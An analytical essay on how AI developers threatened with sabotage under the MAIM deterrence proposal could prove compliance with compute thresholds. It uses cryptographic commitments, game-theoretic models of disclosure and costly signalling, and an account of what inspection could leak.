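# How AI projects under threat of sabotage can prove compliance without revealing their secrets

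## The threat of sabotage and the position of the inspected project

To verify AI development, an outside party checks what a company or state says about the AI it is building. An inspector would look at chips, data, software and records of computation, most of which the owner regards as secret. In 2025 several writers on national security argued that powerful states would sabotage a rival's work rather than let it build AI far ahead of theirs. Under such a threat, a developer that has stayed within the limits could benefit from showing it, but inspection is also a serious risk because the inspector may learn how its models work or where to strike.

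The *project* is the developer under threat of sabotage, whether a company or a state programme. The *verifier* is the rival, or a body acting for it, that checks the project's claims. The *threshold* is the agreed or implied limit beyond which the rival would threaten sabotage. It may be an amount of computation, a level of capability or a type of work.

### Training runs, weights and compute

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers called *weights*. The developer sets them in a *training run*, starting with random weights and feeding in data in batches. After each batch, the software measures the error in the model's outputs and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After many repetitions, the weights encode the model's abilities, so anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for the training.

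Machines fail during long training runs, so the software saves a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*, at intervals. A series of checkpoints, kept with the data and settings, records how the run got from start to end.

Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per weight for each token, where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, would need about 17 days. This estimate is rough, but it shows why compute appeals to policymakers. An outsider who knows how many chips ran, and for how long, can calculate an upper limit on the training compute without seeing the model.

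### Fixing a file without showing it

Much of what follows depends on a project's ability to fix the contents of a record now and reveal all or part of it later. The basic tool is a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file of any size. The widely used function SHA-256 turns the three letters "abc" into 64 characters that begin ba7816bf. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find two different files that give the same string.

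Suppose a project plans a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP and does not want to announce the figure yet. It writes the figure in a file, adds a long random number, hashes the two together and sends the verifier only the resulting string. This string is a *commitment*, a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Without the random number, the verifier could hash every plausible figure and see which one matched. Six months later the project hands over the file and the random number, and the verifier hashes them. If the result matches the string, the verifier knows that the project fixed the figure six months ago.

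A *digital signature* ties a message to its sender. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a given message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A project that signs its commitments therefore cannot later deny having made them.

A project can commit to and sign a false figure as easily as a true one. But it cannot change the figure afterwards, so the verifier can test it against other evidence.

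### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM) in March 2025. Their concern is superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that the only state with superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even undo nuclear deterrence. Its rivals would foresee this and threaten to disrupt the project before it succeeded. The United States and China would each threaten the other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement, each generation designing the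 next.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and kinetic attacks (physical strikes) as the steps of escalation. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, names computing and energy infrastructure as the likely targets of kinetic attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja thought in 2025 that such attacks would work. Their reasons were that frontier training needed billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily, security at most labs was lax, and the supply chains for the best chips were fragile.

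The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages a rival's project whenever it perceives the project as an imminent threat. The project's safety therefore depends on what other states believe about it.

MAIM's proponents also argue for transparency. States will be reluctant to open their data centres to one another without a strong reason, and wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt that nobody could police. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage addresses both problems by giving each side leverage to demand inspections and a means of enforcing agreements. The measures they suggest include checks on where chips are and data-centre inspections assisted by AI systems. Ordinary AI services would also benefit, because states that can tell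 a destabilising project from acceptable use run less risk of attacking a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot.

### The observability problem

All of this assumes that each side can see roughly what the other is doing. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argues that foreign intelligence services can watch chips, data centres and compute, but that these may be poor guides to how close a project is to superintelligence, because better algorithms, new architectures and more efficient learning from data can matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which cost considerably less than its American counterparts and surprised senior US policymakers.

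Fast progress makes AI projects harder to monitor, since a lab might make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understand what is happening. Rivals also have many places to watch. Arnold counted at least a dozen frontier labs in the United States alone, many with several sites, while Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate. A spy who can monitor a project's progress can usually steal its methods too, so more observation may inform rivals but also increase tension.

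Hendrycks and Khoja grant that poor visibility and sudden advances raise the odds of conflict. They deny that this counts against MAIM in particular, because any race to superintelligence would have both problems, and one without deterrence would also lack an escalation ladder and inspections. They argue that rivals would have time to act, because most projections allow a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence.

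This answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it does less to solve it. The remedy is verification, and many of the technologies for that were not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) set out six layers of checks on large-scale AI development and concluded that many of the technologies still needed to be built or stress-tested.

A related dispute is over how clear the red line must be. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats a clearly communicated red line as an essential part of deterrence, and finds that MAIM as proposed does not meet the conditions for stability. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ambiguity can be useful. They note that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently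 destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and that no rival seems keen to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. Ambiguity may help the state making the threat, but a project trying to comply cannot prove that it is below a limit nobody has stated.

### How bad observation endangers a compliant project

Arnold gives an example of a false alarm. American analysts see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Officials in Washington begin carrying out their sabotage plans, and retaliation may follow, although the Chinese programme has not crossed any threshold. A better satellite photograph would not necessarily have prevented the mistake, because the same chips, buildings and power lines can be used to train a frontier model or to answer customers'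 questions.

The rival's incentives make such mistakes more likely. A state that waits for better information may lose its last chance to stop an opponent that really is close, and it may judge this a greater expected loss than the retaliation and escalation that would follow a mistaken strike. Arnold adds that each side knows the other is making the same calculation, so each has a motive to go first.

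A plain denial does little to help a compliant project. Arnold thinks it would be rational for a well-advanced state to spread false information understating its progress in order to avoid sabotage, so a cheating project would then issue the same denial as a compliant one. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt promises about future conduct, writing that American assurances of peaceful use would not comfort Russia.

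Disclosing nothing could be more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state hardens its AI development and dismisses demands for transparency even as others escalate, its rivals will have ample confirmation that its intentions are belligerent. Yet a compliant company has the same commercial reasons as any other to tighten security and keep its work secret. *Against racing to AGI*, which prefers deterrence to a race, also warns that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of ballistic attack alone and would be dangerously unstable. A project that secures itself well and offers no evidence might therefore face fewer but more destructive attacks.

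The project would benefit from *reassurance*, meaning evidence that lowers the rival's belief that the project is over the threshold. This evidence need not be complete. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. It observes that an adversary may doubt whether AI-enabled dominance is possible, whether the United States is on course for it, and whether the United States would exploit it. Given those doubts, a modest gain in the adversary's confidence in US restraint might be enough to keep it from preventive war. The paper is about intentions, which can change with a government. A project that proves what its chips have been computing addresses the factual question of whether anyone is on course for dominance.

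### Who the proof is for

The *rival state* is the hardest audience for a proof of compliance. It has no reason to trust the project or the project's government, and it will suspect any auditor or equipment they chose. It may also care little that the project is a private company, so even a company with no military contracts could become a target. Patell and Guest cite research on the response to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The research found that Chinese military researchers regarded the firm's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

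The *project's own government* can compel answers. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) describes laws and initiatives in the European Union, the United States and China under which oversight bodies audit developers, and developers report on what their systems can do. A home government usually shares the project's interest in keeping its secrets from foreigners, so the project can show it more. But the government might also forbid the project to show a rival anything. Other countries would probably give little weight to the government's assurances about the project, and the United Nations brief says that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight.

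The *public and competing companies* want evidence for other reasons. A company that has agreed to slow down needs evidence that its competitors have slowed down too, or it will speed up again. Competitors are also best able to use a leaked training method.

Sabotage is mainly an option for a rival state. A project's own government can simply order it to stop. A competing company has no missiles to attack a data centre with, and it would be committing a crime if it broke into one.

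### Where matters stood in late 2026

By then, people inside the industry had also called for a slowdown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and two months later he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). That July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, took up their call and recommended that the government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

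As of early December 2026, neither the US nor China had announced any means of checking the other's training runs. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Afterwards,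 Bessent singled out their agreement on human involvement in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Researchers were only slightly further along than the diplomats. Five days after the summit, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discussed approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They judged that the mechanisms varied in maturity and needed more research and testing. Amodo's newsletter essay *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes the bargain that any such scheme would require. The parties would agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, and the project would keep secret its weights, its training and customer data, and any infrastructure details irrelevant to those claims.

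## Why a compliant project would choose to prove it

Even a successful proof of compliance takes weeks of engineers' time, may delay training, and may reveal more to the verifier than the project intended. If the rival was never going to attack, the project gains nothing in return. Whether a proof is worthwhile depends on what the rival already believes and, less obviously, on what other projects do.

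### A model of the choice

The illustrative model below uses invented numbers. A rival cannot see inside a project and thinks there is a probability q that it is over the threshold. If an over-threshold project goes ahead, the rival loses L. Sabotage always stops the project, but the rival then loses c from the operation itself and any retaliation. If the rival does nothing, its expected loss is qL. It therefore attacks when qL > c, or equivalently when q > c/L.

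The project loses V if it is attacked. If it is compliant, it can spend k on a proof that the rival fully accepts. This amount includes staff time and the *confidentiality cost*, which is what the project loses when inspection reveals trade secrets, security details or targets. An over-threshold project cannot obtain a valid proof, however much it spends.

Let c = 20, L = 100 and V = 50, so the rival's cutoff is 20/100, or 0.2. At q = 0.3, the rival attacks any project that stays silent. A compliant project that buys a proof for 10 avoids a loss of 50, so it ends up 40 better off. The proof is worth buying at any price below 50.

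At q = 0.1 the rival leaves silent projects alone, so proving compliance isn't worth even a low k. But suppose that the 60% of compliant projects with the lowest k prove their compliance anyway, perhaps because their customers or home governments want it. Of every 100 projects, 10 are over the threshold and 90 are compliant. If 54 of the compliant projects prove it, 46 projects remain silent, including all 10 that are over the threshold. The probability that a silent project is over the threshold rises to 10/46, or about 0.22. This is above the rival's cutoff, so it now attacks silent projects that it previously left alone, even though they haven't changed their behavior.

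With these numbers, the tipping point comes when about 56% of compliant projects have proved compliance. The general formula for this share is 1 − q(L − c)/(c(1 − q)). A more trusting rival, starting from q = 0.05, would sabotage silent projects only after 79% of compliant projects had proved compliance.

Both patterns can be equilibria, meaning that no one gains by changing course alone. Suppose a proof costs 10 for 60% of compliant projects and 60 for the rest. If everyone is silent at q = 0.1, the rival attacks nobody, so no project has a reason to prove compliance. If the low-cost projects all prove compliance, the rival attacks the silent ones. Each low-cost project then does better to prove compliance at a cost of 10 than to lose 50 in an attack, while the high-cost projects do better to stay silent and lose 50 than to prove compliance at a cost of 60. Since the facts are the same in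 both cases, which pattern occurs depends on what each party expects the others to do.

| Starting belief | Compliant projects | Belief about a silent project | Rival's response to silence | Rival's expected loss per project | Average loss of a compliant project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | All silent | 0.30 | Attack | 20 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 60% prove compliance | 0.52 | Attack | 11.6 | 26 |
| 0.1 | All silent | 0.10 | No attack | 10 | 0 |
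| 0.1 | 60% prove compliance | 0.22 | Attack | 9.2 | 26 |

At a starting belief of 0.3, silence by every project cannot last, and both sides do better once the projects with little to lose from openness come forward. At 0.1, openness leaves the rival 0.8 better off and the average compliant project 26 worse off. Most of that loss falls on the projects with a lot to lose from revealing their secrets, which go from losing nothing to losing 50 because other projects were open. One of these might be a lab whose lead depends on a single training method that an inspector could copy.

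The rival still slightly prefers the open pattern and could try to bring it about by announcing that it will treat silence as guilt. At q = 0.1 this threat is a bluff, since a silent project is not worth attacking. But if enough projects believe the threat and prove their compliance, the rival will have good reason to carry it out.

Openness should also deter projects from crossing the threshold, an effect the table misses because it treats the share of offenders as fixed. If every project is silent at q = 0.1, those that cross go unpunished, but if the rival attacks silent projects, those that cross lose 50, so fewer should try it. If every compliant project could prove its compliance at a loss of only 1, all of them would, and the rival would attack only the offenders. The average compliant project would then lose 1 instead of 26, and the rival's expected loss would fall to 2.

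### Whether there is anyone to reassure about

The model assumes that some projects comply. Critics of AI moratoriums often doubt this, because each state seems to gain by racing whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests that claim with a game in which two states either race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing the race, how far ahead the leading state is, how much the winner gains, and how certain the states are that the technology is possible.

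Both states pause out of self-interest if catastrophe looks bad enough, and both race if they fear it less than a rival's head start. Racing happens most easily when they are nearly level. In some cases between these two, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. In a region that Roussel and colleagues call Trust, each state prefers a joint pause to a joint race but will race if it expects the other to.

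Proof is most useful in the Trust case, where a state may be willing to comply but still race because it cannot tell what the other is doing. If both states are bound to race, q is close to 1 and there are hardly any compliant projects to identify. If both would pause regardless, a well-informed rival already has a low q. Roussel and colleagues say that diplomatic trust and signals of intention decide the outcome in the Trust case. They also argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, which would make pausing rational for more states. They cite expert statements, government actions and opinion polls, which are at best an indirect guide to what leaders would do.

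### Unravelling

In the model, silence by everyone is stable at q = 0.1, although a classic result in economics suggests that it should collapse. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller whose closed box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

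The reasoning in the apples example could also apply to compute. Suppose a rival becomes more hostile to a project the more compute it thinks the project has used. The project that has used the least proves its figure. The rival can then infer that any silent project has used more than that, so the project with the next-lowest figure proves its own too. This continues until only the largest user is left, and it has nothing to gain by proving its figure.

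Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again and so has no reputation to protect. But it requires that disclosure be free and that a third party can later check each statement at no cost. The buyer must also know that the seller has the information, and must reason correctly about why the seller might hide it.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but not falsify it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters. Milgrom points out that this is an extreme case of verification, in which the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know."

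A verifier of AI projects is in a much weaker position. After a project has shown it five data centres, the verifier cannot easily tell whether there is a sixth. Milgrom suggested studying the case where the buyer cannot verify how many data items the seller has, but he did not work it out. He solved a different case, where the buyer has time for only a few items. The seller then reports his best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. By this reasoning, a project that chooses which sites to open should expect its rival to think worse of the sites it keeps closed. The verifier could avoid this problem by choosing sites at random, provided that the list of sites is complete.

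The sabotage model also violates a less obvious condition of these results. Grossman's seller gets a higher price for every improvement in the buyer's opinion, whereas a rival either attacks or does not. When the rival's belief that a project is not complying is already below the cutoff for attacking, lowering it from 0.1 to zero gains the project nothing, so no project has a reason to prove compliance first and start the unravelling. At q = 0.3, a compliant project does gain by proving it. If proof were free, every compliant project would then provide it, and the rival could infer that any silent project was not complying.

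### When disclosure is costly

If disclosure has any cost, unravelling stops before everyone discloses. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed this in 1983 for a manager who has private news about a firm's value and would help competitors by publishing it. According to Zhu's slides, *Verrecchia (1983)*, investors price a disclosing firm at its expected value minus the cost of helping competitors, called the proprietary cost, and minus a discount for risk. They price a silent firm at the average value of all the firms that would have stayed silent, also minus a discount for risk. The manager therefore discloses only when the news is better than some threshold.

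Suppose, for example, that a firm is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, disclosure costs 10, and investors ignore risk. The threshold is then 20. Firms worth less than that stay silent, and investors value them at 10, their average worth. A firm worth exactly 20 gets 10 either way, because disclosing leaves it with 20 minus the cost of 10. If disclosure costs 20, the threshold rises to 40. If disclosure is free, the threshold falls to zero and every firm discloses, as Grossman and Milgrom found.

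In Verrecchia's model, managers have different news but all face the same cost of disclosing it, so the firms that stay silent are the ones with the worst news. In the sabotage model, compliant projects all have the same good news, but proving it would expose more valuable secrets for some than for others. The silent group therefore includes both offenders and compliant projects with valuable secrets. A rival that treats silence as guilt will often be wrong, but attacking may still be its best choice.

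Costly disclosure can also be wasteful. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is best for society, and that governments should subsidise sales without disclosure rather than make disclosure compulsory. A seller who pays to reveal high quality gets a better price, but much of that gain comes at the expense of other sellers. Jovanovic warned that the result seems to hold only if sellers cannot misrepresent quality.

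The lower half of the table shows the same kind of waste, since compliant projects sacrifice a lot for a small gain to the rival. In the upper half, proof prevents attacks, and the waste disappears. Jovanovic's objection therefore applies mainly to projects that nobody was about to attack. His remedy is hard to apply here. The nearest equivalent would be a promise by the rival not to attack silent projects, but the rival would want to break that promise as soon as its belief passed the cutoff.

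A rival also has less reason to read silence as a sign of guilt if it knows that some compliant projects lack the means to prove their compliance. Most AI projects are in this position today because many of the tools are immature. This excuse will weaken as the tools improve, which could put pressure on projects that have not agreed to anything. A project that starts disclosing may also find it hard to stop. Proving its compliance once shows that its k is low, so a rival will judge its later silence more harshly than the silence of a project that never disclosed.

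### The case for staying opaque

A project might instead choose to keep its rival uncertain. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) studies this choice for a small power that may have acquired advanced weapons, facing a big power that is deciding whether to attack it. The big power's leader may be a dove, who never attacks, a hawk, who always attacks, or an opportunist, who attacks a small power he knows to be unarmed but is deterred by weapons in normal hands. The small power can admit or refuse inspectors, who never make mistakes.

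An unarmed small power has reason to refuse inspection, which would invite the opportunist to attack. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt", a phrase from writing on Iraq's weapons programmes. An armed small power may also refuse. There is a small chance that its leader is "crazy" and might share the weapons with terrorists. Such a leader values the weapons most, so the big power may take an open display of them as a sign of craziness and attack. Since both have reasons to hide, unravelling never starts. An equilibrium with no inspections always exists, and so does one in which the small power's capabilities are always revealed.

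Ambiguity can even help the big power. Under full disclosure, the small power always tries to arm, because being visibly unarmed is dangerous. Under ambiguity it may not try, because the big power's doubt already protects it. If weapons are expensive enough, but not so expensive that the small power would never have bought them, every kind of big-power leader is better off with ambiguity. If they are cheap, the small power probably tries to arm either way, and at least some opportunists prefer to know the truth.

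Disclosure can help or hurt the small power. Doubt about whether it is armed deters the milder opportunists, who would attack if they knew it was unarmed. But when it is armed, the same doubt leads some of the more aggressive ones to attack by mistake, though seeing its weapons would have deterred them. Disclosure is better for the small power when these mistaken attacks do it more harm than the doubt prevents, after accounting for the burden of inspection.

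This reasoning does not apply directly to an AI project under threat of sabotage. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, weapons tend to protect their owner, but under MAIM a project draws an attack by crossing the threshold. Proof of compliance therefore gives a rival little reason to bomb a data centre. The project's fear must be that the rival will exploit proof of weakness in some other way, such as by speeding up its own programme or pressing harder in a trade dispute.

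Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, describes the diplomatic version of this fear. Advocates of nuclear arms control in Washington, Beijing and Moscow must worry that if they look too eager, the other side will demand concessions elsewhere in return for an agreement. Weisiger thinks pressure from other states and international organisations can help somewhat, because neither rival then has to ask first. An AI project could benefit in the same way if a third party asked all projects for evidence at once.

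We can use the model to work out when the fear of looking weak justifies silence. Suppose that a proof leads the rival to exploit the project's weakness with probability h, causing a further loss of W. At q = 0.3, with k = 10 and V = 50, the project should still prove compliance if 10 + hW is less than 50. If W is 80, that holds unless the rival is more likely than not to exploit what it learns. So when a rival is already inclined to attack, silence is better only if exploitation is both likely and about as damaging as sabotage. At q = 0.1, silence was already the better choice, and the fear of looking weak strengthens the case for it, at least until enough other projects come forward.

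A well-designed proof can also preserve some ambiguity. It could show a rival that a project stayed under a limit of 10^26 FLOP without revealing whether the project used nearly all of that amount or a hundredth of it. A guided tour of the research programme would reveal much more.

Projects with several audiences have a better case for opacity. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with two enemies, one that would attack if the country were weak and another that would strike first if it were becoming strong. Ambiguity can be an equilibrium in this model, depending on how hawkish the enemies are and how good their intelligence is. An AI project could face a similar problem if one rival would sabotage it for being advanced and another would take advantage of it for being behind.

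Philip Bond and Yao Zeng reach a related result in a setting with no threat of attack. Their *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) considers a sender who dislikes risk and does not know what the audience wants. A firm with very volatile cash flows, for example, would please some investors and put off others. Firms at both extremes stay silent and accept a middling price, while those in between disclose. Bond and Zeng cite a study in which top business schools were the least likely to publicise their rankings and middling ones the most likely. Real senders, then, often stay silent even when they have nothing shameful to hide. If AI projects behave the same way, the most and least advanced would be the slowest to open up, and the most advanced are the ones that rivals worry about.

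### Costly signals

Diplomats have long tried to reassure rivals without proof by making a sacrifice that an insincere state would supposedly refuse to make. Patell and Guest apply this idea to American restraint in using powerful AI. They exclude restraint in building it, so their results apply only indirectly to a project trying to stay below a threshold. They sort these sacrifices, known as costly signals, into four kinds, according to when the state makes the sacrifice and whether its size depends on the state's later conduct.

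| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example | Effect in their games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge | Works if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Part of the cost of mobilising troops | None, because an aggressive state pays too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a base abroad | None, for the same reason |
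| Reducible cost | Now, with money back for good conduct | Assets held in escrow | Works on the same condition as tying hands |

In these games, State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way against all others indefinitely. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and State B does not know which. State A sends a signal, and State B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, State A gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

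Suppose that each side would lose 20 in a war and that an aggressive State A would gain 200 by exploiting the advantage. A restrained State A would give up at most 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 220, because it would avoid the war and also gain the 200. The aggressive state would make any sacrifice that the restrained one would, so State B can't tell from the sacrifice which kind of state it faces.

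A penalty for breaking a pledge works differently. If the penalty is at least 200, an aggressive state also makes the pledge but has no reason to break it. State B still does not know which kind of state it faces, but it no longer needs to. With a smaller penalty, the aggressive state makes the pledge, waits until it has the advantage, and then breaks it. Patell and Guest find that tying hands in this way can reveal a state's type only if we also assume that an aggressive state has its own fear of leaving the advantage unused. If that fear harms it at least as much as a war would, and the penalty is at least 220, it would rather fight now than make the pledge.

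Real penalties of that size are hard to find. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift* problem. A signal has to hold in a future where the state is far stronger than it is today and sums that now look large may seem trivial. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it. Other governments normally punish bad faith in later dealings, but a state with overwhelming power might not need those dealings.

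Escrow would make the penalty more concrete. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. They admit that it is hard to decide how many chips to deposit, and that an aggressive state might take them back by force. A similar deposit might work better for a project below the threshold, because it would gain less from cheating and be less able to overpower the host.

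The United States could also offer *foreclosure guarantees*, which are steps that would leave it unable to exploit an advantage even if it wanted to. It might build only AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them no matter who asks. But developers cannot yet make refusals reliable, and a restricted system might still help to design an unrestricted successor. Adversaries would also need to know that no other highly capable systems existed. Staying below a compute threshold is a simpler form of foreclosure because it does not depend on how a model behaves. But adversaries would still need to know that the project had no *undeclared compute*, meaning AI chips or work that it has not reported.

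A valid proof of compliance persuades a rival because an over-threshold project cannot produce one. Unlike a costly signal, it does not need to be expensive to be convincing, so a proof that costs 1 reassures the rival as much as one that costs 40. A project therefore gains nothing by making its proof more costly, and an expensive gesture that an offender could copy, such as a lavish tour of one clean data centre, should not reassure a careful rival.

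Some measures can provide both evidence of compliance and a costly signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that mobilising an army both sinks costs and ties hands. Permanent monitoring equipment in a data centre might do the same, because the project cannot recover the cost of installing it and removing it later would alarm the rival at once. By Patell and Guest's reasoning, the sunk cost is worth little, but the prospect of alarming the rival gives the project a reason to remain compliant.

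Evidence about compute does go out of date. In Patell and Guest's *type shift* problem, a restrained state may become aggressive because its leaders change or because power changes them. If this happens with probability p, State B holds back only while p is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from being exploited. This is the same rule as the cutoff c/L in the sabotage model, and it also applies to a compliant project that may cross the threshold after its last proof. Suppose the rival fully accepts a proof but thinks there is a 2% chance each month that the project will cross. With a cutoff of 0.2, the proof protects the project for about eleven months. At 5% a month, it protects the project for only about four, so a project that rivals consider volatile would have to incur k several times a year.

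## What inspection can cost the project

The sabotage model treats the cost of a proof, k, as a single number. The harm from revealing secrets is the hardest part of k to estimate, because it depends on what the inspector sees, who else finds out, and whether the project can repair the damage.

### What an inspector could learn

An inspector who could open every door and file at a frontier project might come away with any of the following.

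| What leaks | Who gains most | Can the project undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone with enough chips to run the model | No. The thief can use the model at once |
| Algorithms and training methods | Competitors and rival states that train their own models | No, but the methods lose value as the field moves on |
| Training data | Competitors, who save the cost of collecting it | No, though old data loses some of its value |
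| Code | Competitors, and attackers looking for flaws | Partly. The project can fix flaws but cannot take back a design |
| Cluster layout | Saboteurs and military planners | Only by rebuilding or moving |
| Security arrangements | Thieves and saboteurs | Mostly, if the project knows what leaked. Passwords are quick to change, but walls are not |
| Customers' data | Intelligence services, criminals and the customers' own competitors | No, and much of the harm falls on outsiders |
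| Pace of progress | A rival deciding whether to race or attack | Partly. The information goes out of date |
| Total training compute | Anyone estimating the scale of the project | No, but it gives away much less |

Weights are the worst thing to lose. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. At one gigabyte per second, a thief could copy the weights in under four minutes, whereas training them took 17 days in the earlier example.

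A compute total is far less useful to a thief. A competitor who learns that the total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP can work out that the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens is about 10^24, but not either number. However, if the finished model beats others that used the same compute, competitors also learn that the project has better methods or data, and roughly how much better.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers what a monitor might learn while checking that a training run stayed below a compute threshold. The monitor might ask about chip inventories, the connections between chips, network traffic and the training workload. The answers could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites support national-security work, and how a leading lab organises its most valuable process.

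Small disclosures also add up. Daley points out that a series of summary reports could reveal the timing of a lab's experiments, and that a rival could combine the reports with satellite images, power consumption, hiring and publications. The rival can also keep the reports and analyse them later with better AI, so the project has to allow for what a future system might infer from data that looks harmless today.

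### Commercial and national-security losses

If a competitor learns a training method, the company loses money. Suppose a secret method cuts the cost of a $2 billion training run by a quarter. Each competitor that copies it saves $500 million per run, and the company's cost advantage disappears. In principle, a government that wanted the inspection badly enough could compensate the company, but money is a poor remedy if a hostile state learns how to disable the cluster. Daley does not put a dollar figure on either kind of loss.

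Commercial and security damage overlap. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, assume that governments care most about protecting their military forces, followed closely by their economic power. They note that industrial espionage becomes a security problem if it makes an adversary more powerful. A leaked training method could do both kinds of damage, because a rival state's labs could use it as easily as a commercial competitor could.

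A company and its government may disagree about what to protect. The government might be willing to give up a company's trade secret to lower the risk of war, while the company might see little harm in a tour that revealed which halls are used for military work. Industry has shaped inspection rules before. According to Vaynman and Volpe, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspection during the negotiations for the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets.

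### The transparency–security trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals keep arming when an agreement to stop would save both of them money. The usual answer is that each fears the other would cheat in secret, but this doesn't explain why states refuse to let in enough inspectors to remove that fear.

Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. For AI, the first is the project's state and the second is its rival. In each period, the monitoring state either takes a costly action, such as an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers to settle the issues in dispute. The other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer. Costly action or a rejected offer ends the game in conflict. If the other state accepts, it then decides whether to invest secretly in arms.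 The investment may fail. The monitoring state may also detect it, and is more likely to do so if the other state has admitted monitors. But admitting them can also help the monitoring state in any later conflict.

Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Some range of transparency may meet both conditions.

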